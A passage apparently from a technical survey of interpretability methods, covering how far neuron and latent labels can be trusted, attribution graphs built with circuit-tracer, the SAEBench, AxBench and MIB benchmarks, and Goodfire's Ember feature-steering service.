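| 4 to 8 | 40 | 20 |
| 0 to 4 | 66 | 13 |

A page showing the top 20 activations would suggest that the latent responds only to Star Wars, but just 53 of the 126 tokens, or 42%, are about Star Wars. Weak activations have less influence on the model, so it may be fairer to weight each token by its activation. If the three groups have average activations of 9, 6 and 2, Star Wars still accounts for only 59% of the total activation. A researcher who sees the latent fire weakly on a new prompt would have little reason to conclude that the model is representing Star Wars.

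Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested how far labels can be trusted. They studied the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had scored highest, and read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. The explanations had a precision of 0.64, so when one implied that the neuron would activate, it was wrong about a third of the time. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concept. The error rate may be lower for SAE latents with newer explainers, but the result shows that even explanations with high scores can be unreliable.

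Attention heads have the same problem. Anthropic had earlier identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues viewed it in HeadVis, none of its top examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to have the more general function of finding content that the model is about to repeat. Another head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and its examples suggested that it did so for all years from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence and found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

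Sampling texts across the whole range of activations is a simple remedy. Bricken and colleagues' browser already included examples from lower levels as well as the top. An explainer given these examples is more likely to write a label that covers them, and a scorer that uses them will penalise a label that doesn't.

Researchers can also write texts to try to prove the label wrong, such as "my cat" for the neuron that responds to cats after a colour. Luger and colleagues did this for a head whose examples were a confusing mix of places and people. They guessed that it attends to the odd one out, and wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. Many of the head's ordinary examples still didn't fit this pattern, so the test confirmed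 only part of what the head does.

Neither remedy shows whether a latent or a description affects the model's output; testing that requires an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on an NLA whose text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the text to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. Steering changed the rhyme about half the time. Neuronpedia users can steer with a latent in a similar way, but they should also try a random direction of the same length, because steering far enough in almost any direction will change the answer.

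## circuit-tracer and public attribution graphs

Each page on Neuronpedia covers one latent, but a model's answer usually depends on many. To explain an answer, a researcher needs to know what activated each latent and what that latent affected. An attribution graph estimates this for one prompt. Its nodes are tokens, active latents and possible outputs, and each edge's weight is one node's contribution to another.

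*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed the method on two of Anthropic's closed models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The core of the method came from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), which traced paths between transcoder latents. When Anthropic published the method in March 2025, outsiders could browse the published graphs but could not make new ones for those models.

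On 29 May, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open library that makes attribution graphs for open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows program, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research added it to its Neuronpedia website, which Johnny Lin leads. The library initially supported Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's transcoders, and Llama 3.2 1B. About two weeks later, Lin reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025) that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs.

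### Building the graph

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its whole input, so there is no simple way to measure how much a latent before it contributed to one after it. circuit-tracer therefore replaces each MLP with a transcoder, either a single-layer one or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). However, with the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

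To make up for this, the library measures the difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's output at each token and adds it back as a constant, so the output on this prompt matches the original model's exactly. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

The library also fixes the attention weights, and the number that each normalisation step divides by, at their values from the original run. TransformerLens users treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant for the same reason. Everything between one latent and the next is now linear, so the edge from a latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is

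$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder direction, and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a change from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. A CLT latent writes to several layers, so its edge is a sum over those layers.

If $s$ has an activation of 5 and $w$ is 0.6, the edge from $s$ to $t$ is 3. If the other edges into $t$ are 1.5 and −0.5, all three sum to 4, which is the value of $t$ before its activation rule (ignoring any constant bias). One backward pass gives all the edges into $t$. These edges are exact for the frozen model, whereas attribution patching, which also uses gradients, only estimates effects.

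Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. An invented example shows how the algorithm ranks the nodes:

| Node | Edges into it |
|---|---|
| output "Austin" | 6 from "say a capital", 2 from the token "Dallas", 2 from an error node |
| "say a capital" | 3 from "Texas", 1 from an error node |
| "Texas" | 4 from the token "Dallas" |

The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and divides each by the total entering the same node. "Texas" then supplies 3/4 of the input to "say a capital", which supplies 6/10 of the input to "Austin", so the influence of "Texas" on the answer is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. "Dallas" has this path and a direct one, for a total of 0.65. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these fractions, the influence through paths of every length is

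$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The error nodes account for the remaining 0.35. The share from tokens, here 0.65, is called the replacement score and measures how much of the graph a researcher can trace back to the prompt.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, this threshold left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236. Researchers also limit how many latents they compute edges for, because large graphs use too much memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used at most 7,500 and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) kept 4,096, so two papers could publish different graphs for the same prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computed each graph in a few seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

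Reading the graph is the slow part. Researchers look at the texts that most activate each important latent, label the latent, and group latents that have the same function on this prompt into a "supernode". Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

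The graph is a hypothesis, because the transcoders may compute the same output differently from the MLPs. Researchers test it by changing latents in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first latent. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse for later ones.

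### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, used the library to look for the intermediate step in Gemma 2 2B. Making the graph takes a few lines:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

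model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(
    model, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is")
```

In the annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues link to on Neuronpedia, two groups of latents lie between "Dallas" and "Austin":

| Group | Active at the token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

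The path runs from the token "Dallas" to the Texas group, then to the capital-city group, and then to "Austin". Attention has to carry information about Texas from "Dallas" to "is". The graph includes the result of that step but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

For the intervention, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California latents. They ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas latents by −4 and setting the California latents to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21 only. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento", previously outside the top five, rose to 30%.

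The answer "Sacramento" is better evidence than the drop in "Austin", since few disturbances would produce the capital of California. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) suppressed the groups one at a time, and both results fit the two-step explanation. Without the Texas group, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and without the capital group, it answered "Texas".

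These tests don't show how much the model normally relies on the intermediate step, because the multipliers push the latents far outside their usual range and the graph also has paths from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the prompt and the type of transcoder. Hanna and colleagues give the prompt above in their text, but their probability chart has "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They also say they used a CLT with 2.5 million latents, but the linked graph seems to use Gemma Scope's single-layer transcoders. It includes latent 5943 in layer 21, which Lin identifies as a Gemma Scope latent for cities.

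### Greater-than in GPT-2

Goodfire wrote its own version of the method and tested it on a task that GPT-2 Small performs by a partly known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 latents and made an attribution graph for a prompt with the starting year 1711. They selected the latents with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, then varied the starting year and calculated each latent's direct effect on every possible answer.

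Several of the latents promoted larger numbers, as expected, but they behaved less neatly than the neurons. One of the most influential latents mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 after 90. A second affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

The strangest latent promoted even years after odd ones. It also fired on "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. A few top-activating texts are weak evidence for that, and whether a year is odd or even has no obvious bearing on which year is later.

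Goodfire could not explain why the top texts and the calculated effects often disagreed. For example, in its top texts, the latent that favoured years above 60 fires just before the largest year in a series. One possible reason is that the calculation considers each latent alone and leaves out its effects through later latents. Goodfire also chose all the latents from a single prompt, so it would have missed any that matter only after 1742. The study shows that the method finds relevant latents with little manual work. Because Goodfire did not intervene on the latents, the study does not show that GPT-2 depends on them in the way the graph suggests.

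### The August 2025 review

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind covered this and other replications in a joint review. EleutherAI had written a separate open library, Attribute. The graphs generally made sense and reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, though they had gaps and contained latents that nobody could interpret. The review also reports direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

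Some patterns in the graphs could come from either the model or the transcoder. When a model looks for a rhyme with "bent", the graph contains latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with some for the correct ending. The model may combine rough rules like these, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces. The graphs for addition are similarly ambiguous. They show a lookup table with separate latents for particular combinations of digits, whereas earlier research found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure because their training rewards them for preserving information but not shape.

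The review also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2. CLTs had better replacement scores than single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically better. Skip connections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, which is a reason to be careful with Gemma Scope 2's skip-transcoders. They did give some advantage on Llama 3.2 1B, however. Training a transcoder further to match GPT-2's predictions improved the predictions but slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

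### What the graphs leave out

Holding attention fixed can leave the most interesting part of a computation out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". This is how an induction head works, and older methods could find it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it recognised 1945 as correct.

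An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If the latents at each token fully described the residual stream there, the score would split into contributions from pairs of latents:

$$\Big(\sum_m a_m q_m\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_n b_n k_n\Big) = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\,(q_m\cdot k_n)$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the latents' activations at the two tokens, and $q_m$ and $k_n$ are what the latents add to the query and the key. With 100 active latents at each token, there are 10,000 pairs of latents for each head and each pair of tokens.

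OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind the training library described earlier, has made this practical for one small model. Its Complete Replacement Models replace the MLPs and also replace the attention layers with a sparse component called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia could make these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Clicking on a Lorsa node lists the pairs of latents that contributed most to its attention, so a user can see why information moved between two tokens. Replacing attention adds another approximation, and therefore another possible source of error.

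Error nodes are hardest to avoid on unusual prompts. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to those words. Better transcoders reduce the problem. In one comparison, a CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a graph built with single-layer transcoders. Building the graph from the model's own neurons avoids reconstruction error altogether, and researchers have reproduced one of Anthropic's case studies this way in Llama 3.1 8B, but neurons are generally harder to interpret.

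The graphs also contain only active latents. Claude has "can't answer" latents that other latents switch off when it recognises a name. If it then invents a fact about that person, the graph will omit the "can't answer" latents, even though their inactivity is important to the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts, but Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine them into a coherent mechanism. Long prompts are also difficult to graph because the number of active latents grows with prompt length. In August 2025, Neuronpedia accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens.

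The library works only on models that have transcoders for every MLP. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists sets for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 3 up to 14 billion parameters, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. A third party publishes that package from its own copy of the code, so it may differ from the original library. For other models, someone has to train the transcoders first, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did to study how Gemma 3 4B handles images. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for training CLTs and making graphs from them. However, single-layer transcoders are still the more realistic choice for large models, despite their lower replacement scores, because CLTs need so many computing resources when a model has many layers.

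## SAEBench, AxBench and MIB as shared tests of methods

Attribution graphs, sparse dictionaries, probes and steering vectors are all used to make claims about the inside of a trained network, and there is usually no independent record to check those claims against. For example, nobody can mark an attribution graph right or wrong when it shows how Gemma 2 2B arrives at "Austin" as the capital of the state containing Dallas, because nobody knows how the model really does it.

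Researchers therefore use indirect measures. The easiest to calculate is a proxy, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, but it may have little to do with whether the latents match concepts. A downstream task, such as steering a model towards a topic, measures something people want, but a method can succeed at it without describing the model correctly. In a causal test, researchers change the activations that a method picks out and check whether the output changes as predicted. This tests the method's claim about the model more directly, but the result depends on the values that replace the original activations, as it did for GPT-2's three name heads in the first section.

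The remaining option is to test methods on models whose circuits are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that implement known algorithms, so researchers can compare the circuit a method finds with the real one. In these models, ACDC, which removes connections that make little difference to the output, found the true circuits much more reliably than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. ACDC's results did not differ significantly from those of a faster gradient-based method. Each model runs only one algorithm. Failing on such simple models is a bad sign for a method, but success is only weak evidence that it works on a language model.

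### SAEBench's eight tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M to compare seven designs, and scored them in eight ways:

| Test | Procedure | Sign of a good SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction | the model predicts text almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | have a language model label a latent, then use the label to predict where it fires | the predictions are right |
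| Sparse probing | train a probe for a known concept on one, two or five latents | the probe is accurate |
| Feature absorption | look for words that a "starts with S" latent should fire on but doesn't | there are few gaps |
| RAVEL | swap latents so that the model places Paris in Japan | the country changes and the language stays French |
| Unlearning | push biology latents to negative values | the model fails hazardous biology questions but keeps other knowledge |
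| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | zero the gender latents feeding a classifier that confuses gender with profession | the classifier gets better at profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | zero the latents for one class | only that class's probe gets worse |

Researchers had justified most new SAE designs by their better reconstruction at a given L0, the number of active latents. But an SAE can do well on this measure without explaining anything. With unlimited latents, for example, it could reserve one for every possible activation and reconstruct each perfectly with an L0 of 1.

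For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But Matryoshka had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, so anyone choosing by reconstruction would have rejected the design that seemed to separate concepts best.

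Width had a similar effect. Wider dictionaries generally reconstructed better and had latents that were easier to label, but most designs became worse at isolating concepts, probably because they split each concept into finer pieces. Matryoshka was much less affected, and its SCR scores generally improved with width. Its advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions. They don't combine the eight results into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary.

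### Noise in the SAEBench scores

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench and SAELens, later audited the benchmark. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each can separate them:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
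|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 latents, another SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as this one for the difference to be meaningful. The most reliable test, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

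Averaging several runs reduces noise, but SCR and TPP have a worse fault, which is that they can rank poor SAEs above better ones. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so an untrained SAE scored higher than a trained one. Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, and compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one made from those directions. SCR with 10 latents ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

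That removes two of Matryoshka's five wins. RAVEL and sparse probing did better in the audit, and Chanin did not audit absorption. The artificial data are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what an SAE assumes real activations to be. It is therefore hard to excuse a test that fails on these data, though one that passes could still mislead on a real model.

The reliable tests have limits too. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, four of which were reconstruction measures. Tests of an SAE's usefulness can distinguish very different designs, but most can't detect the small changes by which designs usually improve. Chanin also cites a 2026 result from Korznikov and others in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability and sparse probing, so a high score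 means little without a random baseline.

### AxBench against simple baselines

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with other ways of doing two jobs: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each. (Wu had also led the work on pyvene, which runs the benchmark's interventions.)

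AxBench uses 500 concepts for each layer, drawn from Neuronpedia's labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied ordinary texts without it. Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples are designed to mislead by using a related word in another sense. For a concept about rivers, one might be a text about a bank that lends money.

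The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answers everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A language model acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The three combine into a harmonic mean:

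$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets nothing. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
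| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference between two averages, which takes a few lines of code, beat the SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. The linear probe, another simple method, detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAEs. Prompting steered far better than every method that edits activations except ReFT-r1, which came close on the smaller model.

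Much of the SAEs' failure at detection comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A wrong label doesn't lower the other methods' scores, because GPT-4o-mini writes their training texts from the label itself. However, choosing latents that were better at detection didn't improve steering. The detection task also looks too easy, because counting words scores 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote most of the others, so trained methods could have scored higher by recognising which model wrote each text.

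### The case for SAEs on AxBench

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that most latents either respond clearly to a concept in the input or have a clear effect on the output, and few do both. They kept only latents with a high "output score", which estimates the effect on the output. On AxBench, these latents steered better than any other activation-based method at layer 31, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. Their unfiltered SAEs also scored higher than in the original AxBench study. Arad and her colleagues suggest that the sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference, and either would make it harder to compare scores between papers.

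Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their own questions. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 of the site's forums and looked for latents that fire often in posts with one tag and rarely in others. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. They present this as a difference from AxBench, though Wu and colleagues also describe choosing a strength for each concept.

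On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is weak because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, so the tags are probably easier, and LoRA might have improved on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score alone, which easier tags wouldn't explain.

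This supports a narrower claim than their title, which says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Well-labelled latents steer much better than AxBench suggested, but nobody in this exchange has tested these latents against the difference between averages on the same new concepts. The method also steered Llama 3.1 8B poorly with Llama Scope's SAEs.

In one example, with an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly, and the judge gave this 1.5 out of 2. With a "Spain" latent, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for production use.

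It is still unclear how best to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores, as most methods do, is suboptimal across several tasks. It also reports that latents pointing in similar directions to a probe often steer about as well.

### Scoring a circuit in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around causal tests. It evaluates methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and its tasks include completing the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Researchers submit results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on held-out examples.

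In the circuit localisation track, a method ranks the connections, or edges, between a model's components by importance. The test keeps the top few percent and gives every other edge the value it would have on a counterfactual prompt, such as one where the natural answer is "John". If $m$ is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

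where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. Suppose the full model gives 4, the empty circuit −2, and a circuit with 20% of the edges 3.4 (all invented numbers). Then

$$f(C) = \frac{3.4-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{5.4}{6} = 0.9$$

The circuit recovers 90% of the model's preference for "Mary". Another circuit of the same size might give 5.2, which makes $f$ equal to 1.2. Its preference for "Mary" is stronger than the whole model's because it leaves out components that weaken that preference.

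Whether 1.2 is better than 0.9 depends on the purpose, so MIB has two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and zero is best. Here are two invented methods:

| Share of edges kept | $f$, method A | $f$, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
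| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, A has a CPR of 0.785 and a CMD of 0.015 over this range, and B has a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.19. B's higher CPR means it is better at finding parts that help with the task, while A's lower CMD means it is better at describing what the model does.

The best method on average was a version of attribution patching that averages gradients at five points between the two inputs instead of using the gradient at one. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Patching every edge directly scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen, where the gradient method scored 0.02. Direct patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it. It also tests one edge at a time, whereas evaluating a circuit involves removing thousands at once.

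*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which three teams entered circuit methods. One team averaged the importance scores that four methods gave each edge, which raised the CPR on GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43 and left the CMD at 0.03. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and had especially good CMD scores. No team won overall, and the teams did not submit results for many combinations of model and task. The scores do not account for computing time.

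### Finding a variable in MIB

The causal variable localisation track tests whether a method can find where a model stores one step of a calculation. A person adding 17 and 25 carries a 1. For 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If a method has found the activations that hold the carry, copying them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

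| What the swap copies | Position of the right choice | Country of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by Distributed Alignment Search | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed Alignment Search, which users can train with pyvene, scored highest on almost every test. SAE latents did no better than individual entries of the activation vector, which are supposed to be harder to interpret. On Gemma 2 2B, every method did about as well as chance at finding the carry in addition. Mueller and colleagues point out that the model may not compute a carry at all, in which case the methods were right not to find one.

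In the competition, one team raised the score for countries from 58 to 70 by adding a nonlinear function to Distributed Alignment Search, though a simplified version made no progress on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can learn to compute almost any variable itself, and so can find variables the model doesn't have. A method could therefore score higher while describing the model less accurately.

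### Methods that fit the format

Distributed Alignment Search trains on the same kind of swap that MIB scores. SAEs learn their latents before anyone has chosen a task, and MIB's training data is used only to select among them. Part of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from Distributed Alignment Search being trained for the test, and Mueller and colleagues treat this supervised method as a target for unsupervised ones.

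The circuit track has a similar bias. Methods that search with counterfactual activations beat versions that use averages, as one would expect when the test itself uses counterfactual activations. MIB also includes one model with a planted circuit, in the style of InterpBench. On that model, ordinary attribution patching identified the true edges better with averages (AUROC 0.78) than with counterfactual activations (0.73). The method with the best overall results scored 0.71. Patching every edge directly, instead of estimating the effects, scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking at 0.44. These results cover one small model and one task, but this is the only part of MIB that compares a circuit with a known answer.

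The two area scores also weight every circuit size equally, so half of the result depends on circuits that keep at least half of the model's edges. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1% of the edges, its CMD would rise by only about 0.01, even though circuits that small are the ones a person could hope to study. Attribution graphs hardly fit the format, since each covers a single prompt and its nodes are latents, while MIB requires one ranking of the model's own edges for a whole task.

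Most of these tests also start from an already named concept or task. A researcher who can name a concept can collect examples and use the difference between averages, which AxBench suggests is the better choice. Sparse dictionaries are most useful when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, but none of the three benchmarks rewards a method for finding something unexpected. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that SAEBench's tests with known concepts examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents, and that its metrics may miss what researchers learn from inspecting the latents by hand.

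## Commercial feature control and outside access to closed models

Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that a written instruction usually steers a model better than an SAE latent does. At about the same time, in December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial service that let customers find and adjust latents in two Llama models over the internet. Anyone can download those models, so customers were paying for the convenience of not needing their own GPUs, dictionary or labels. Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights, so outsiders can study the internals only with the developer's permission.

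### What a call to Ember did

Goodfire's *Quickstart* and Goodfire's *Accessing Features* document the calls. To make Llama 3.3 70B talk like a pirate, a customer could write:

```python
import goodfire

client = goodfire.Client(api_key=GOODFIRE_API_KEY)
variant = goodfire.Variant("meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct")

pirate = client.features.search(
    "talk like a pirate", model=variant, top_k=5)
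variant.set(pirate[0], 0.5)

answer = client.chat.completions.create(
    messages=[{"role": "user",
               "content": "Tell me about the Andromeda Galaxy"}],
    model=variant)
```

The search compared the phrase with the features' labels and returned the closest matches. The variant is a short list of edits that the customer's program sends with each request. The edits don't change the model's weights, so customers can share one copy of the model.

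Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the edit worked in an earlier preview on Llama 3 8B. At one layer, the server ran the SAE's encoder on the residual stream $x$ to get the latents $h$. It changed one latent from $h_i$ to $\tilde h_i$, decoded the result, and added back the part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels:

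$$\tilde x = x + (\tilde h_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. If the pirate latent is at 0 and the customer sets it to 5, the server adds $5d_i$ to the stream. If the latent is already at 2, the server adds $3d_i$. In the preview, customers could also block a feature by setting its latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces.

Customers who didn't know which features they wanted could supply two sets of conversations, and Ember returned the features that best distinguished them. Auto Steer needed only a short description, from which it generated the contrasting examples. Edits could also depend on other features. For example, `variant.abort_when(pirate_features > 0.75)` stopped the answer if the pirate features rose above 0.75. Other calls listed the features active in a conversation, or returned their values at every token so that the customer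 could train a classifier.

### The evidence for feature steering

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* tests the pirate feature on the question about Andromeda at a range of strengths and has Claude score each answer for coherence and pirate style. A few pirate phrases appeared at 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many were wrong, and the model gave measurements in knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but Claude still gave the answer a high score because nobody had asked it to check the facts. This is a single prompt, but it shows that a steering score can be high even when an answer's facts are wrong.

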